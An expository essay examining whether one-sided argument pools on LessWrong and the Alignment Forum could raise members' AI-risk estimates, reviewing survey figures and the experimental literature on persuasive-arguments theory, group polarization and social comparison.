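# One-sided argument pools on AI safety forums and persuasive-arguments theory

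## The forums, their risk estimates and what group polarization is

Social psychologists developed persuasive-arguments theory in the 1970s to explain why people who already lean one way tend to lean further after talking to each other. According to the theory, they hear more arguments for the side they favour than for the other, some of those arguments are new to them, and each one that seems sound moves them a little. A group can therefore reach a more extreme view through steps that each seem reasonable to the person taking them, without anyone conforming to the majority or trying to look good.

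LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are an obvious place to test persuasive-arguments theory. Users of these two linked websites have argued for years about whether advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and many regulars think the chance is high. Their estimates may be high because the arguments are good. But if arguments for a higher estimate (pro-risk arguments) circulate there far more than arguments for a lower one (anti-risk arguments), the theory predicts that readers' estimates will rise whether or not the full set of arguments supports the rise. Whether the forums have this imbalance is an open empirical question.

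### The two forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of AI that escapes human control, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about thinking well. Its core texts are the Sequences, a long series of his essays on probability, bias and belief. AI was a background topic from the start and is now one of the site's main subjects. The non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure runs the site. Anyone can register, and readers' votes and a small team of moderators determine how visible a post is.

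The same team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018 for technical research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post directly. Everything they post also appears on LessWrong, and LessWrong posts can be shared to the Alignment Forum. Because the sites overlap this much, it makes sense to treat them as having a single argument pool, meaning all the arguments on a question that members could bring to a discussion.

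Far more people read LessWrong than write on it. Between November 2021 and November 2023, 454 people wrote the 901 posts with the site's tags for AI risk and alignment, and 1,622 people commented on them. The site as a whole gets about 1.7 million visits a month.

LessWrong's readership is harder to describe. A volunteer runs a roughly annual census of the site. When he announced the newest edition, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), which stayed open until about 8 January 2026, he described its demographic questions as the best view anyone has of who uses the site. The previous edition, which opened in December 2024, drew only 279 people. About 27% of those who answered the question had written a post that reached the front page, and he did not believe that share held for the whole readership. The median respondent was 31, nine in ten were male at birth, and about half lived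 in the United States. Only 15% worked in AI, and 47% of those asked said they did not belong to the AI alignment community. Many LessWrong members are not AI safety researchers, which matters for every figure below.

### What members and outsiders estimate

A risk estimate is a person's stated probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People in the field often call it P(doom). Public figures' estimates span nearly the whole scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that the chance is effectively zero.

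The closest thing to a risk estimate for LessWrong members as a whole is a census question about global catastrophe of any kind, which does not mention AI. In the 2024 census, the median answer was 30% and the mean 39%. The middle half of respondents ranged from 10% to 65%, a very wide spread for a community that outsiders tend to think holds one opinion. An earlier version of the question asked for the chance that humanity *does* make it to 2100. The label on the 2024 results includes the word "fixed", which presumably means that the organiser had reversed the question. If he had not, the 30% would be the median estimate of the chance of survival.

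Figures for AI in particular come from people who work on the risk, a group that only partly overlaps with the forums' writers. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports a 2021 survey in which about 117 of these people were sent two questions and 44 replied. The most recent figures are from February 2026, when 59 people at an invitation-only summit of AI safety leaders gave estimates and agreed to publication.

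Two groups outside the forums make a useful contrast. The first is researchers with papers at the leading AI conferences and journals, whom Katja Grace and her colleagues polled in autumn 2023. Grace (2024) summarised the answers for a forum audience in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, and *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, a forum post written to find newer polls, gives the median as about 5%. The second is an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026, and its published summary gives medians but not the number of respondents.

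| Who answered | When | Number | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census respondents | Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | 236 | Global catastrophe, any cause | 30% |
| People working on AI risk | 2021 | 44 | A future far worse than it could have been, because of too little technical safety research | 20% |
| The same people | 2021 | 44 | The same outcome, because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended | 30% |
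| AI safety leaders at a summit | Feb 2026 | 59 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 in the whole survey | Extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction | about 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | May–June 2026 | not stated | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | not stated | The same | 10% |

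Judging by the last column, the safety people are about five times as worried as the wider field. Some of that gap must be real, but it is hard to say how much because hardly any two rows measure the same thing. If AI systems took control permanently and left everyone alive, that would count as a catastrophe for the summit's attendees but not for the expert panel, which was forecasting mass death. The 2023 researchers had no such threshold, only an example of an "extremely bad" outcome.

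The panel's figures are also conditional: 2% if AI remains a capable assistant through 2030, and 10% if it matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. At the summit, 73% of respondents thought it at least as likely as not that AI able to automate more than 90% of today's jobs would exist by 2035. Their 25% is therefore more comparable to the panel's 10% than to its 2%, and the disagreement may be more about how fast AI will improve than about how dangerous fast improvement would be.

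Question wording also adds noise to the estimates. When Grace's group ran a similar poll in 2022, the median chance of human extinction or a similar outcome from AI in general was 5%, while the median for the same outcome from a human failure to control AI was 10%, even though the first question includes the second. Different respondents answered the two questions, which may fully explain the inconsistency, but that would mean two samples from the same population can give medians that differ by a factor of two. The safety researchers' answers have the same problem. Another survey in their field asked about existential catastrophe from AI without specifying a cause, so its median should have been at least as high as the 20% and 30% in the table, but it was 10%. Its organisers suspected that some respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction", although the survey had warned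 them against it.

The estimates also depend on who replies. A commenter on Grace's post pointed to the 15% response rate and argued that researchers who find the subject overblown would be the most likely to ignore the invitation. If so, the 5% is too high for the field. The same worry applies more strongly to a summit on existential risk, whose attendees already take an interest in the subject.

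The forums' members probably hold higher risk estimates than AI researchers at large, but nobody has measured the difference cleanly. Explaining why estimates *rise* would require answers from the same members at several dates. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its panel to question the same people repeatedly, but it gives no separate figure for forum members. The figures for LessWrong members and safety researchers come from whoever replied to each survey.

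### Groups that move further the way they lean

Until the 1960s psychologists mostly believed that discussion moves people's opinions toward the middle. Experiments from the 1920s and 1930s had shown that group judgements settled near the average of members' individual judgements. In 1961 James Stoner, then a master's student at MIT, tested this on decisions about risk. Participants advised fictional characters on what to do, first alone and then in a small group that had to agree on an answer (Gould and Walker, 2019, *Group Polarization*). The groups recommended riskier choices than their members had alone, a result that became known as the risky shift.

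The first explanations were specific to risk. One was that a group spreads the blame, so each member worries less about a bad outcome. Another was that people who love risk are also confident and persuade the others. A third was that going over a gamble repeatedly makes it feel familiar and therefore safe. But researchers then found that groups whose members leaned towards caution before they talked became even more cautious afterwards, which none of these explanations can account for.

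In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same effect in attitudes unrelated to risk. They had French secondary-school students discuss Charles de Gaulle, whom they rather liked, and Americans, whom they rather disliked. Discussion strengthened both attitudes. According to Gould and Walker, the two researchers concluded that groups are likely to shift in this way when the topic means something to their members. AI safety forums, where people debate the end of the world, seem to meet that condition.

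Group polarization happens when a group whose members mostly start on the same side of an issue moves further in that direction together. The name often misleads people at first, because newspapers call a country polarized when its two camps drift apart. Gabbay (2019), in *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment*, gives a testable definition. If all of a group's members start on one side of an issue's neutral point, the group polarizes when its average position is further from that point after discussion than before. He adds that the effect typically appears on questions of judgement and not on ones like maths problems, where someone can demonstrate the right answer. The probability of an AI catastrophe is clearly a question of judgement.

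The definition is awkward to apply to risk estimates because a probability of catastrophe has no agreed neutral point. If neutral is 50%, a group with a median estimate of 25% leans towards survival, and group polarization should lower its estimate over time. If neutral is whatever informed outsiders think, say 5%, the same group leans heavily towards catastrophe, and its estimate should rise. Persuasive-arguments theory partly avoids this problem because it holds that the balance of arguments determines the direction of the shift, regardless of where the midpoint is.

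Three different processes could explain the forums' high risk estimates. Members may have heard many more arguments for high risk than against it, and raised their estimates because the arguments seemed sound and new. They may have learned where other members stand and raised their estimates to compare well with them, which psychologists call social comparison. Or people already worried about AI may have joined and stayed while the unworried lost interest and left.

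Selection of that last kind would not be group polarization, since it can raise the average without anyone changing their estimate. There is some reason to take it seriously. In the 2024 census, 22% of respondents had found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, and another 17% through the blog of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had become known for his writing on LessWrong. These readers had chosen the forum's style, and possibly some of its common opinions, before they opened a thread on AI.

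The survey data do not separate the three. Field polled 111 AI experts, and those who knew least about ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned. On a five-point scale of agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Exposure to the arguments may produce concern, but worried people also read about what worries them and take jobs in the field. Field leans toward the first explanation when he recommends better communication of the basic concepts. His sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship programme.

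### The claim as a chain of premises

The idea under examination is that arguments, honestly handled, could account for at least part of the high estimates. It goes in steps:

1. The argument pool on the forums is one-sided: members meet pro-risk arguments much more often than anti-risk ones.
2. Each member samples from that pool, and what they happen to read leans the way the pool leans.
3. They weigh each argument fairly, giving it the credit it deserves on its merits.
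4. Their risk estimates rise anyway, because a fair verdict on every argument they met does nothing about the ones they never met.

An argument pool can be one-sided because one side has more arguments, because its arguments circulate more widely, or because they are stronger. If pro-risk arguments prevail on the forums because they are stronger, risk estimates should rise. One-sidedness is a problem only if pro-risk arguments are more numerous or more widely circulated than their strength warrants.

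Members also differ in which posts they read. The organiser of the census ignores most of the AI posts and supposes that some other member reads nothing else. He observes that the two of them see rather different websites. That member would be heavily exposed to a lopsided pool of arguments, while the organiser would see little of it.

The third step assumes, for the sake of argument, that forum members are free of the groupthink and motivated reasoning critics often allege. The claim is interesting because the problem arises even then. Members may also be biased, which would be a second reason for their estimates to be too high or too low.

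The third step does not necessarily lead to the fourth. A reader who knows that the supply of arguments leans one way can discount the tenth argument for doom or look for the missing replies, and then the estimate need not rise. Forum members are better placed than most to think of this, because the Sequences include an essay on the mistake of drawing conclusions from evidence that someone has filtered, and 41% of the census respondents said they had read all or nearly all of the Sequences.

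## How persuasive-arguments theory explains a shift, and the experiments behind it

Persuasive-arguments theory is chiefly the work of Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, social psychologists at the University of Michigan. It seeks to explain group polarization, in which people who already favour the same option favour it more strongly after they talk. Burnstein and Vinokur argued that such people can still learn from each other because they often favour the option for different reasons, and each can give the others a reason they lacked.

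### From a pool of arguments to a new position

According to persuasive-arguments theory, a culture supplies a pool of arguments on both sides of any question. The balance of the pool depends on how many arguments each side has and how persuasive they are. Someone who considers the question alone thinks of a few of these arguments and takes a position that fits them. Other people think of a different few, but because they all draw on the same pool, most of them lean the way it leans. Proietti (2016), in *Understanding Group Polarization with Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, summarises laboratory evidence that the number and persuasiveness of the arguments on each side correlate strongly with the positions people take before any discussion.

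In discussion, group members tell each other some of their arguments. An argument that everyone already knew changes nobody's mind, because they have already taken it into account, and an argument that nobody mentions has no effect either. Opinions shift only because of partially shared arguments, which some members know and others do not. Stasser and Titus (1985), who studied how groups pool what their members know, pointed out that Burnstein and Vinokur had drawn much the same distinction. Stasser and Titus advised looking at how information is spread across members before discussion, as well as at how much of it supports each option.

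Suppose two forum members both think an AI catastrophe is fairly likely. One thinks so because an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to resist shutdown. The other thinks so because companies in a race will cut corners on safety. After they talk, each of them has both reasons and becomes more worried.

How far an argument moves someone depends on its validity and its novelty, the terms used in *Novel argumentation and attitude change* (Vinokur and Burnstein, 1978). Validity here means how acceptable the argument seems to the hearer, whether or not it is logically sound, so a fallacy that convinces everyone has high validity. Novelty means how new the argument is to the hearer.

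The theory therefore explains why groups usually move further in the direction they already lean. The arguments that only some members know come from the same pool as the ones everybody knows, so they tend to favor the same side, though there are important exceptions.

For a probability, it is convenient to do the sums in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. If each argument has a weight that reflects how convincing the hearer finds it, the theory comes to something like this:

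log-odds after discussion = log-odds before + weights of the new pro-risk arguments − weights of the new anti-risk arguments

An argument the hearer already knew appears nowhere on the right-hand side except inside "log-odds before".

### Three members who agree

Suppose three forum members would each put the risk at 10% before hearing any arguments. Each then learns two arguments that the risk is higher and one that it is lower, and each argument shifts a person's log-odds by 0.5 in its direction. A probability of 10% is a log-odds of about −2.2. The three arguments together add 0.5, which gives −1.7, or about 15.5%. All three members now have the same estimate, so a survey would find complete agreement.

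Now they meet and tell each other everything they know. The result depends on whether they had learned the same arguments:

| Their pro-risk arguments | Their anti-risk arguments | What each member knows afterwards | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | The same one | 6 pro-risk, 1 anti-risk | 57.5% |
| The same two | The same one | 2 pro-risk, 1 anti-risk | 15.5% |
| The same two | All different | 2 pro-risk, 3 anti-risk | 6.3% |
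| All different | All different | 6 pro-risk, 3 anti-risk | 33% |

In every row the members begin with the same estimate and the same two-to-one ratio of arguments, but their final estimates range from 6% to 57.5%. The final estimate depends as much on which members already know which arguments as on the ratio. In the third row, three people each know more arguments for high risk than against it, yet discussion lowers their estimate below the 10% they would have given with no arguments.

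This complicates a simple account of the forums. Suppose everyone on LessWrong has read the same few famous pro-risk arguments, while the objections are scattered across comment threads and individual blogs. A member could easily know more pro-risk arguments than objections, but most of the arguments they hadn't yet heard would be objections. Discussion should then lower estimates of risk, provided people raise the objections they know.

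The numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has shown that a typical argument about AI shifts the log-odds by 0.5, which would multiply the odds by about 1.65, and real arguments differ greatly in strength. The sums also assume that the arguments are independent, but many pro-risk arguments share a premise, such as the claim that AI systems will become far more capable than people. Someone who doubts that premise should discount all of them together. If the six pro-risk arguments in the first row restate only two points, the estimate should have stayed at 15.5%, and the members who reach 57.5% have counted the same evidence three times.

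Once the three members in the example have told each other all their arguments, a second meeting would change nothing. Under the theory, a forum's estimates can keep rising over years only if new arguments keep appearing or new members who have not heard the old ones keep joining.

The last row shows a case where two versions of the theory predict different results. After the discussion, the members know six arguments against three, which is the same ratio as before. If people add arguments up, their estimate more than doubles. If they average the arguments they know, it stays the same. *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts* (Hinsz and Davis, 1984) reports an experiment in which the number of arguments and their persuasiveness both had a significant influence. It concluded that the weighted-average version of the theory was incomplete because it did not account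 for the number of arguments. On a forum with a large archive, the number of arguments could therefore change readers' views even if the ratio of pro-risk to anti-risk arguments stayed the same.

Proietti argues that sorting arguments into two piles is a simplification. An argument can undermine another without bearing directly on the question. For example, the claim that benchmark scores overstate what AI systems can do is not about catastrophe, but it weakens any pro-risk argument that extrapolates from those scores. His model treats a debate as a network of arguments that can support or attack one another. Each participant knows part of the network, and after a full exchange everyone knows all of those parts.

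The model starts with two people who each know a different argument against some claim. When they pool their arguments, each has two against it, so both become more opposed, and neither has made a mistake. If a third person joins who knows an argument in favour, the pool contains both sides and the matter is closer to a tie. The model is qualitative, so it gives the direction of a shift but not its size. But it establishes that group polarization can happen among people who only share and accept information, which the claim about the forums requires.

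### Experiments on the balance of arguments

Most of the evidence comes from choice dilemmas, the kind of problem Stoner used. A participant reads about someone who must choose between a safe option with a modest payoff and a risky option with a large one, and says how likely success would have to be before the risk was worth taking. Participants also write down arguments on each side. They then exchange arguments, rate them for persuasiveness and novelty, and answer the question again. Some dilemmas typically produce a shift towards risk and others a shift towards caution.

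In 1974, Ebbesen and Bowers directly tested whether the balance of arguments matters by varying the proportion of risky to cautious arguments that people heard. People's choices moved with the proportion, towards risk when most of the arguments were risky and towards caution when most were cautious. For a forum with a one-sided pool, this is the result that matters most, because the experimenters set the balance, and it did not come from what the participants already thought.

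A one-sided set of arguments can shift people's choices even without group discussion. In *Information weighting, familiarization, and the risky shift*, 160 people worked on six choice dilemmas, either alone or in groups of five. Some developed only arguments that the risky choice would turn out well, while the rest did tasks unrelated to risk. Developing the arguments produced a shift towards risk (p < 0.025), but group discussion had no detectable effect. People who worked alone shifted as much as groups when the relative number of arguments for risk was the same.

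Someone who spends an afternoon listing ways an AI could escape human control is doing roughly what those participants did, and may come away more worried without reading any posts. In the experiment, though, the instruction to argue for one side gave participants a strong hint about which answer the experimenter expected, so some of the shift may have come from politeness.

In their experiments, Burnstein and Vinokur tried to separate the arguments people give from the positions they hold, since an ordinary discussion reveals both. In 1973, they had group members argue either for the choice they had really made or for the opposite one, so that what a speaker said no longer reliably showed what he thought. Groups shifted when members defended their real choices and largely failed to shift when members argued against them. According to the theory, this happened because people have better arguments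 for what they believe than for what they do not.

In their 1974 paper on partially shared arguments, Vinokur and Burnstein looked at the arguments people had for different kinds of dilemmas. They linked the direction of a group's shift to the balance of those arguments and to how many members already had them. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that controls the proportion of arguments on each side would provide, because whatever makes a dilemma invite bold answers may also make bold arguments easy to think of.

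In the 1975 experiment, participants learned what other people had chosen on a dilemma. Some then had time to write down their thoughts about that dilemma, while others had to write about a different one. Only those who could think about the original dilemma shifted. Burnstein and Vinokur inferred that when we learn that others disagree with us, we try to work out why, and the arguments we come up with change our minds. If they are right, a forum member who sees only a list of other people's risk estimates may still be persuaded by arguments he thinks of himself.

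According to Proietti, the experiments taken together show that polarization requires an exchange of arguments and that debating face to face has no additional effect. He counts the second finding against social comparison. That seems too quick, because readers can also infer something about a writer's preferences from a written argument for a risky choice. But the finding makes it more reasonable to apply this research to websites, where nearly all discussion takes place in writing.

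### Whose opinion moves

A group's average can become more extreme without any individual becoming more extreme. *Group-Induced Extremization*, by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, made this point in a review of ten early studies, all of which had found that discussion made positions more extreme. The effects were often small. In the French study, the average attitude to de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18 on a scale from −3 to +3, and the average attitude to Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09.

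In the studies that included a control group, people who answered again without a discussion did not shift, so the shifts were not a result of asking the same question twice. Three of the studies also asked members for their private opinions after the group had agreed on an answer, and the shift was still there. One study reanalysed older data in which people had judged the likelihood of events from 0% to 100%, which is close to a risk estimate, and these judgements also became more extreme.

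The reviewers' explanation was that in most of these experiments a majority started on one side and a minority on the other, and the minority moved. They give the example of four people whose positions on a scale from −5 to +5 are +5, +2, +1 and −2. If discussion moves the dissenter to 0 and nobody else changes position, the average rises from +1.5 to +2, so the group has polarized. But the members' average distance from the neutral point falls from 2.5 to 2, so as individuals they have become more moderate.

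A forum's median risk estimate could rise in the same way, with sceptics raising their estimates while the worried members keep theirs. If a survey reports only medians, readers cannot distinguish this from a general rise in estimates.

The reviewers offered two reasons why a minority would move. More of the arguments in the discussion favour the majority, and some of those arguments will be new to some members. Minority members may also feel pressure to conform, particularly when the group has to agree on an answer, as nearly all of these groups did. The studies are therefore equally consistent with persuasive-arguments theory and conformity. Lamm and colleagues found one study in which individual positions also became more extreme, which they attributed to arguments for the side that most or all members had initially preferred.

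### Arguments or comparison

In the social comparison account, arguments have no essential role in the shift. People want to see themselves, and be seen by others, in a good light, and they assume they hold the admirable view a little more firmly than most. When discussion reveals that others hold it just as firmly, they move further in that direction to stay ahead.

Two observations seemed to support this account. People predict that others will choose less boldly than they do, and they admire choices bolder than their own. *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do* describes two experiments with 122 female undergraduates and explains both observations differently. People predicted less extreme choices for others than they made themselves because they were less certain about what others would choose. They admired extreme choices because they took them as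 a sign that the person had persuasive reasons. On this reading, a forum member who respects somebody for a confident 90% estimate is giving them credit for arguments he has not yet heard.

In most experiments the two theories predict the same thing, because a majority of the group starts out on one side. Vinokur and Burnstein looked for a case where the predictions differ, and found one in groups split into two opposed camps of similar size. If people compare themselves mainly with their own camp and want to stand out in its direction, the gap between the camps should widen. If arguments cause the shift, the gap should narrow, since each camp hears arguments it has been missing.

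The two experiments in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* put 455 undergraduates into groups made up of opposing camps. The camps moved a long way towards each other. The groups also showed the usual polarization, but it was small by comparison. The camps converged less on more popular topics, as persuasive-arguments theory predicts if people already know the arguments on those topics. The experiments count heavily against the version of social comparison in which people exaggerate the view of their own camp. They count less against a version in which people move towards the view of the whole group, since that would also bring the camps together.

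In 1977, Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued that social comparison motivates people to shift, and that arguments make the shift easier by justifying a move they already want to make. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that persuasive-arguments theory was an adequate explanation by itself.

Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis combined 33 independent effects from 21 published articles. The average correlation was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and about 0.44 for social comparison. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so neither process is negligible. Isenberg concluded that the two processes occur together and that the effect of arguments tends to be larger.

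These two figures come from different experiments, each of which tried to let one process operate while holding the other back. They therefore don't show that arguments cause about two thirds of a typical shift. On LessWrong, both processes can operate at once, because a post comes with an argument, a familiar name, a score that shows what other readers thought of it and, quite often, the writer's own risk estimate.

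The relative influence of the two processes may also depend on the question. Jerold Hale tested this in a dissertation whose first experiment varied how ambiguous the dilemmas were. As ambiguity increased, the effect he attributed to social comparison grew and the effect he attributed to people's own arguments shrank. His second experiment used ordinary group discussion, and groups shifted only when ambiguity was low. The chance that a technology not yet built will kill everyone is a very ambiguous question. If Hale's first result applies to the forums, social comparison may have a larger effect there than the 1986 averages suggest. If his second result applies, discussion of any kind may shift opinions less.

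### Why like-minded groups do not always polarize

Most political parties, churches and chess clubs plainly do not become steadily more extreme for as long as their members keep talking. Persuasive-arguments theory can seem to predict that they all would, because people who agree with each other nearly always have more to say for their own side than against it.

The theory does not make this prediction, because it concerns the arguments that some members have not yet heard, and those can lean the other way, as in the third row of the table. Also, as the three-member example shows, a group stops moving once its members have shared all their arguments.

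The reply makes the theory hard to test, though. If a like-minded group polarizes, a defender of the theory can say that its members still had arguments to share, and if it doesn't, that they had run out. Unless someone measures which arguments each member knows before the discussion, the theory fits either outcome. Experiments avoid this problem when they control which arguments people hear, as Ebbesen and Bowers did. A study of a forum would have to find out what members had read before they joined the discussion.

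There is also less laboratory evidence on uniformly like-minded groups than the objection implies. Most of the polarization that Lamm and colleagues reviewed seemed to occur in groups that contained a minority on the other side. LessWrong is probably more like those groups than like a uniformly like-minded one. Its census respondents disagreed so widely about the chance of a catastrophe that any cutoff would leave many of them on each side.

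In real groups, unlike laboratory groups, people also choose whom to talk to. Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache built this into a computer simulation in 2013. *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2017) describes how the simulation works. The attitude of each simulated person, or agent, is a weighted combination of pro and con arguments. Agents have limited capacity, so only some arguments count at any one time, and recently discussed ones count for more.

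At each step the program picks two agents, and the more similar their attitudes are, the more likely it is to pair them, a tendency known as homophily. The first agent then adopts a randomly chosen argument from the second. Since a like-minded partner mostly has arguments for the view they share, the new argument usually supports what the first agent already thought. Over many steps the population can split into two camps, each with its own one-sided set of arguments, which drift towards opposite ends of the scale.

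Agents in this simulation accept whatever arguments they hear. They don't conform, show off, try to move away from people they dislike, or judge arguments unfairly. The arguments available to the population as a whole need not favour either side. A forum's argument pool can therefore be lopsided even when the literature is not, and worried people mostly talking to other worried people could be enough to make it so. The agents' limited capacity matters because, as they gain arguments for their own side, they stop taking account of old ones against it. A reader who kept every argument in mind and gave each its due weight would be harder to push to an extreme.

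The simulation shows only that this can happen. It also produces two hostile camps, while the worry about LessWrong is that a single community will drift one way. LessWrong might be one of the two camps, with the sceptics talking among themselves elsewhere.

### Whether people weigh arguments neutrally

The claim about the forums assumes that members judge each argument on its merits. An experiment on energy policy casts some doubt on this. Hawal Shamon and his colleagues ran it online in Germany in 2017, and Banisch and Shamon (2022) used the data in *Biased processing and opinion polarization* to refine models like Mäs and Flache's. The 1,078 participants each gave an opinion on six ways of generating electricity, including coal, gas and wind, and then read seven arguments for and seven against one of them. They rated the persuasiveness of each argument from 0 to 8 before giving their opinions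 again.

Participants consistently found arguments more persuasive when they matched the opinion they already held, which psychologists call biased processing. Banisch and Shamon built a model in which the strength of this bias can vary. It fitted the participants' attitude changes significantly better than a model in which people treat all arguments alike.

In the model, a balanced set of arguments makes people more moderate by exposing them to the other side, but they also filter what they read in favour of what they already think, which makes them more extreme. Below a certain strength of bias, people become more moderate overall, and above it they become more extreme. The estimated bias was well below this threshold for gas and biomass, and above it for coal, solar power, and wind power on land and at sea.

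The three-member arithmetic gives an idea of how much this could matter. In a hypothetical case, a worried reader starts at 20% and a sceptical reader at 5%, and both read the same seven pro-risk and seven anti-risk arguments. Each gives an argument on their own side the full 0.5 and an argument on the other side half that. The worried reader ends at about 59% and the sceptic at just under 1%. With this much bias, then, a reader can reach a high risk estimate even from a balanced pool.

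However, the evidence for such dramatic effects is weak. Biased ratings are a robust finding across many topics, but experiments disagree about whether reading a balanced set of arguments makes people more extreme. Some found that it does. Shamon and his colleagues found no sign of it in their original analysis of the energy data, even though the later model puts four of the six technologies above its threshold. Their participants were also unpaid volunteers from an online panel, so they may not have been typical of Germans, let alone of people who read about AI in their spare time.

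In the model, a weak bias helps a group unite behind one option faster than it would with no bias. A strong bias splits the group into two opposed camps, and the stronger it is, the longer the split lasts. A community that moved quickly and together towards high risk estimates would therefore fit a weak bias better than a strong one, though good arguments could also explain it.

Biased processing is compatible with Burnstein and Vinokur's theory, because their notion of validity is about how an argument seems to the hearer, and an argument can seem better to someone who already agrees with it. The findings are a problem for models in which all hearers react alike, and for the assumption that hearers weigh arguments fairly.

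The energy experiment cannot show that anyone was unfair. A person with good grounds for an opinion also has good grounds to be suspicious of arguments against it. An engineer who has spent years on wind farms would rightly rate a bad argument against them lower than a layman would. Proietti makes a related point that people who examine unwelcome arguments more closely than welcome ones will find more faults in the unwelcome ones. Two such people can end up further apart after hearing the same arguments, without either being irrational. A forum member who has thought about AI risk for ten years may dismiss a newcomer's objection because he is biased, or because he has heard it before and knows what is wrong with it. He would give the objection the same persuasiveness rating in either case.

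## Whether the shift depends on arguments being new to the reader

Persuasive-arguments theory predicts that rereading a familiar argument will not change people's minds. A careful reasoner would respond the same way, because repeating a piece of evidence does not make it stronger.

If forum members raise their risk estimates only when they meet arguments they had not considered, they may be reasoning well, and any error comes from which arguments reach them. If they also raise their estimates when they reread or restate familiar arguments, they are counting the same evidence more than once, contrary to the premise that they weigh arguments fairly.

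An argument a reader has already seen can still reasonably change their mind. They may have misunderstood or forgotten it, or since learned that someone they trust finds it convincing. The simple form of persuasive-arguments theory leaves out these possibilities.

### The 1978 experiment

Vinokur and Burnstein expected novelty to matter most for arguments that people find highly valid, since a new argument will not persuade someone who rejects it. They tested this in two studies, using arguments that people had produced in response to choice dilemmas.

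In the first study, arguments rated high in both validity and novelty seemed more persuasive than arguments that were either valid but obvious or novel but invalid. In the second, participants read samples of valid arguments, and their attitudes polarized in the direction favoured by the novel arguments rather than the familiar ones.

The second study is better evidence because it found a change in attitude. All its arguments were valid, so it is hard to attribute the result to the new ones being better. The first study only relates some ratings to others, and a person who likes an argument may well call it sound, new and persuasive.

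"Familiar" means something somewhat different in a choice dilemma than on a forum. If the dilemma is whether to leave a secure job for a start-up, the familiar argument is that the start-up might fail, which occurs to nearly everyone within a minute. On LessWrong, a familiar argument is one that members have read in several careful versions over several years. Vinokur and Burnstein showed that obvious points add little to an opinion, but this does not establish that a tenth well-written restatement of an argument adds nothing.

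### Groups that discuss what everyone already knows

New arguments can cause a shift only if members tell each other things the others don't know. Work that Stasser and Titus began in 1985 suggests that they often don't. Their groups of four students chose between three candidates for student body president, one of whom was the best choice given all the information. When every member had read all of it, 83% of groups picked him. In other groups, the researchers divided the information so that each member's share made him look worse than he was. Those groups still had all of it between them, but fewer than a quarter picked him.

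Stasser and Titus argued that discussion favours information that members hold in common, as well as information that supports what they already prefer. They later put the first tendency in a simple formula. If each person who knows an item brings it up with probability p, and n people know it, the chance that anyone mentions it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any given thing they know, a group of four has a 76% chance of discussing something all of them know and a 30% chance of discussing something only one of them knows.

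Persuasive-arguments theory relies on new arguments to explain polarization, which is awkward because those are the arguments least likely to come up. Groups still polarize, so perhaps a few new arguments are enough, or perhaps something else also contributes.

In a forum, which is much larger than a four-person group, common arguments come up far more often than rare ones. If 100 members know an argument and each has a 5% chance of raising it in a given month, it will come up about five times a month on average. An argument that only one member knows will come up about once in 20 months. Someone who reads a fraction of the threads will see the common argument repeatedly and probably never see the rare one.

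The formula assumes that people mention whatever comes to mind, which is probably less true in writing than in conversation. Few people will take the time to write up a point they expect every reader to know. A post also stays on the site after its author stops repeating the argument. Both differences should make a forum better than a committee at spreading unfamiliar arguments, though nobody has measured by how much.

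### Saying the same thing again

Speaking in a discussion may itself change the speaker's views. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of listening in ordinary conversation, because people who say a lot about a subject usually hear a lot about it too. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) devised a way to separate the two in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*.

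Researchers put 140 Colorado undergraduates into groups of four who broadly agreed on five political issues, such as national health care or cuts to the military budget. The students then met in pairs for 15 one-minute exchanges, each speaking for 30 seconds on an assigned issue. Depending on the issue, a student stated their own view zero to six times and heard other people's views zero to five times. The researchers then measured how far each opinion lay from the midpoint of a 29-point scale, so the maximum score was 14.

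Each extra time a student stated his view on an issue, it became 0.09 points more extreme (p < 0.02), so someone who had spoken six times was about half a point more extreme than someone who had never spoken. Each extra time he heard somebody else's view added 0.05, which was not distinguishable from zero. The number of different people he heard did seem to matter. Each additional person added 0.21, although this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051).

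The result for listening fits the novelty account quite well, because a person who gives his opinion for the third time mostly repeats himself, while a third person may offer a new reason. It fits social comparison just as well, because the third person also adds to the number who agree. Brauer and colleagues said they could not distinguish the two explanations with their data.

The result for speaking is harder to reconcile with the theory. A student explaining his view on health care for the sixth time gets no new arguments from doing so, unless he thinks of them as he speaks.

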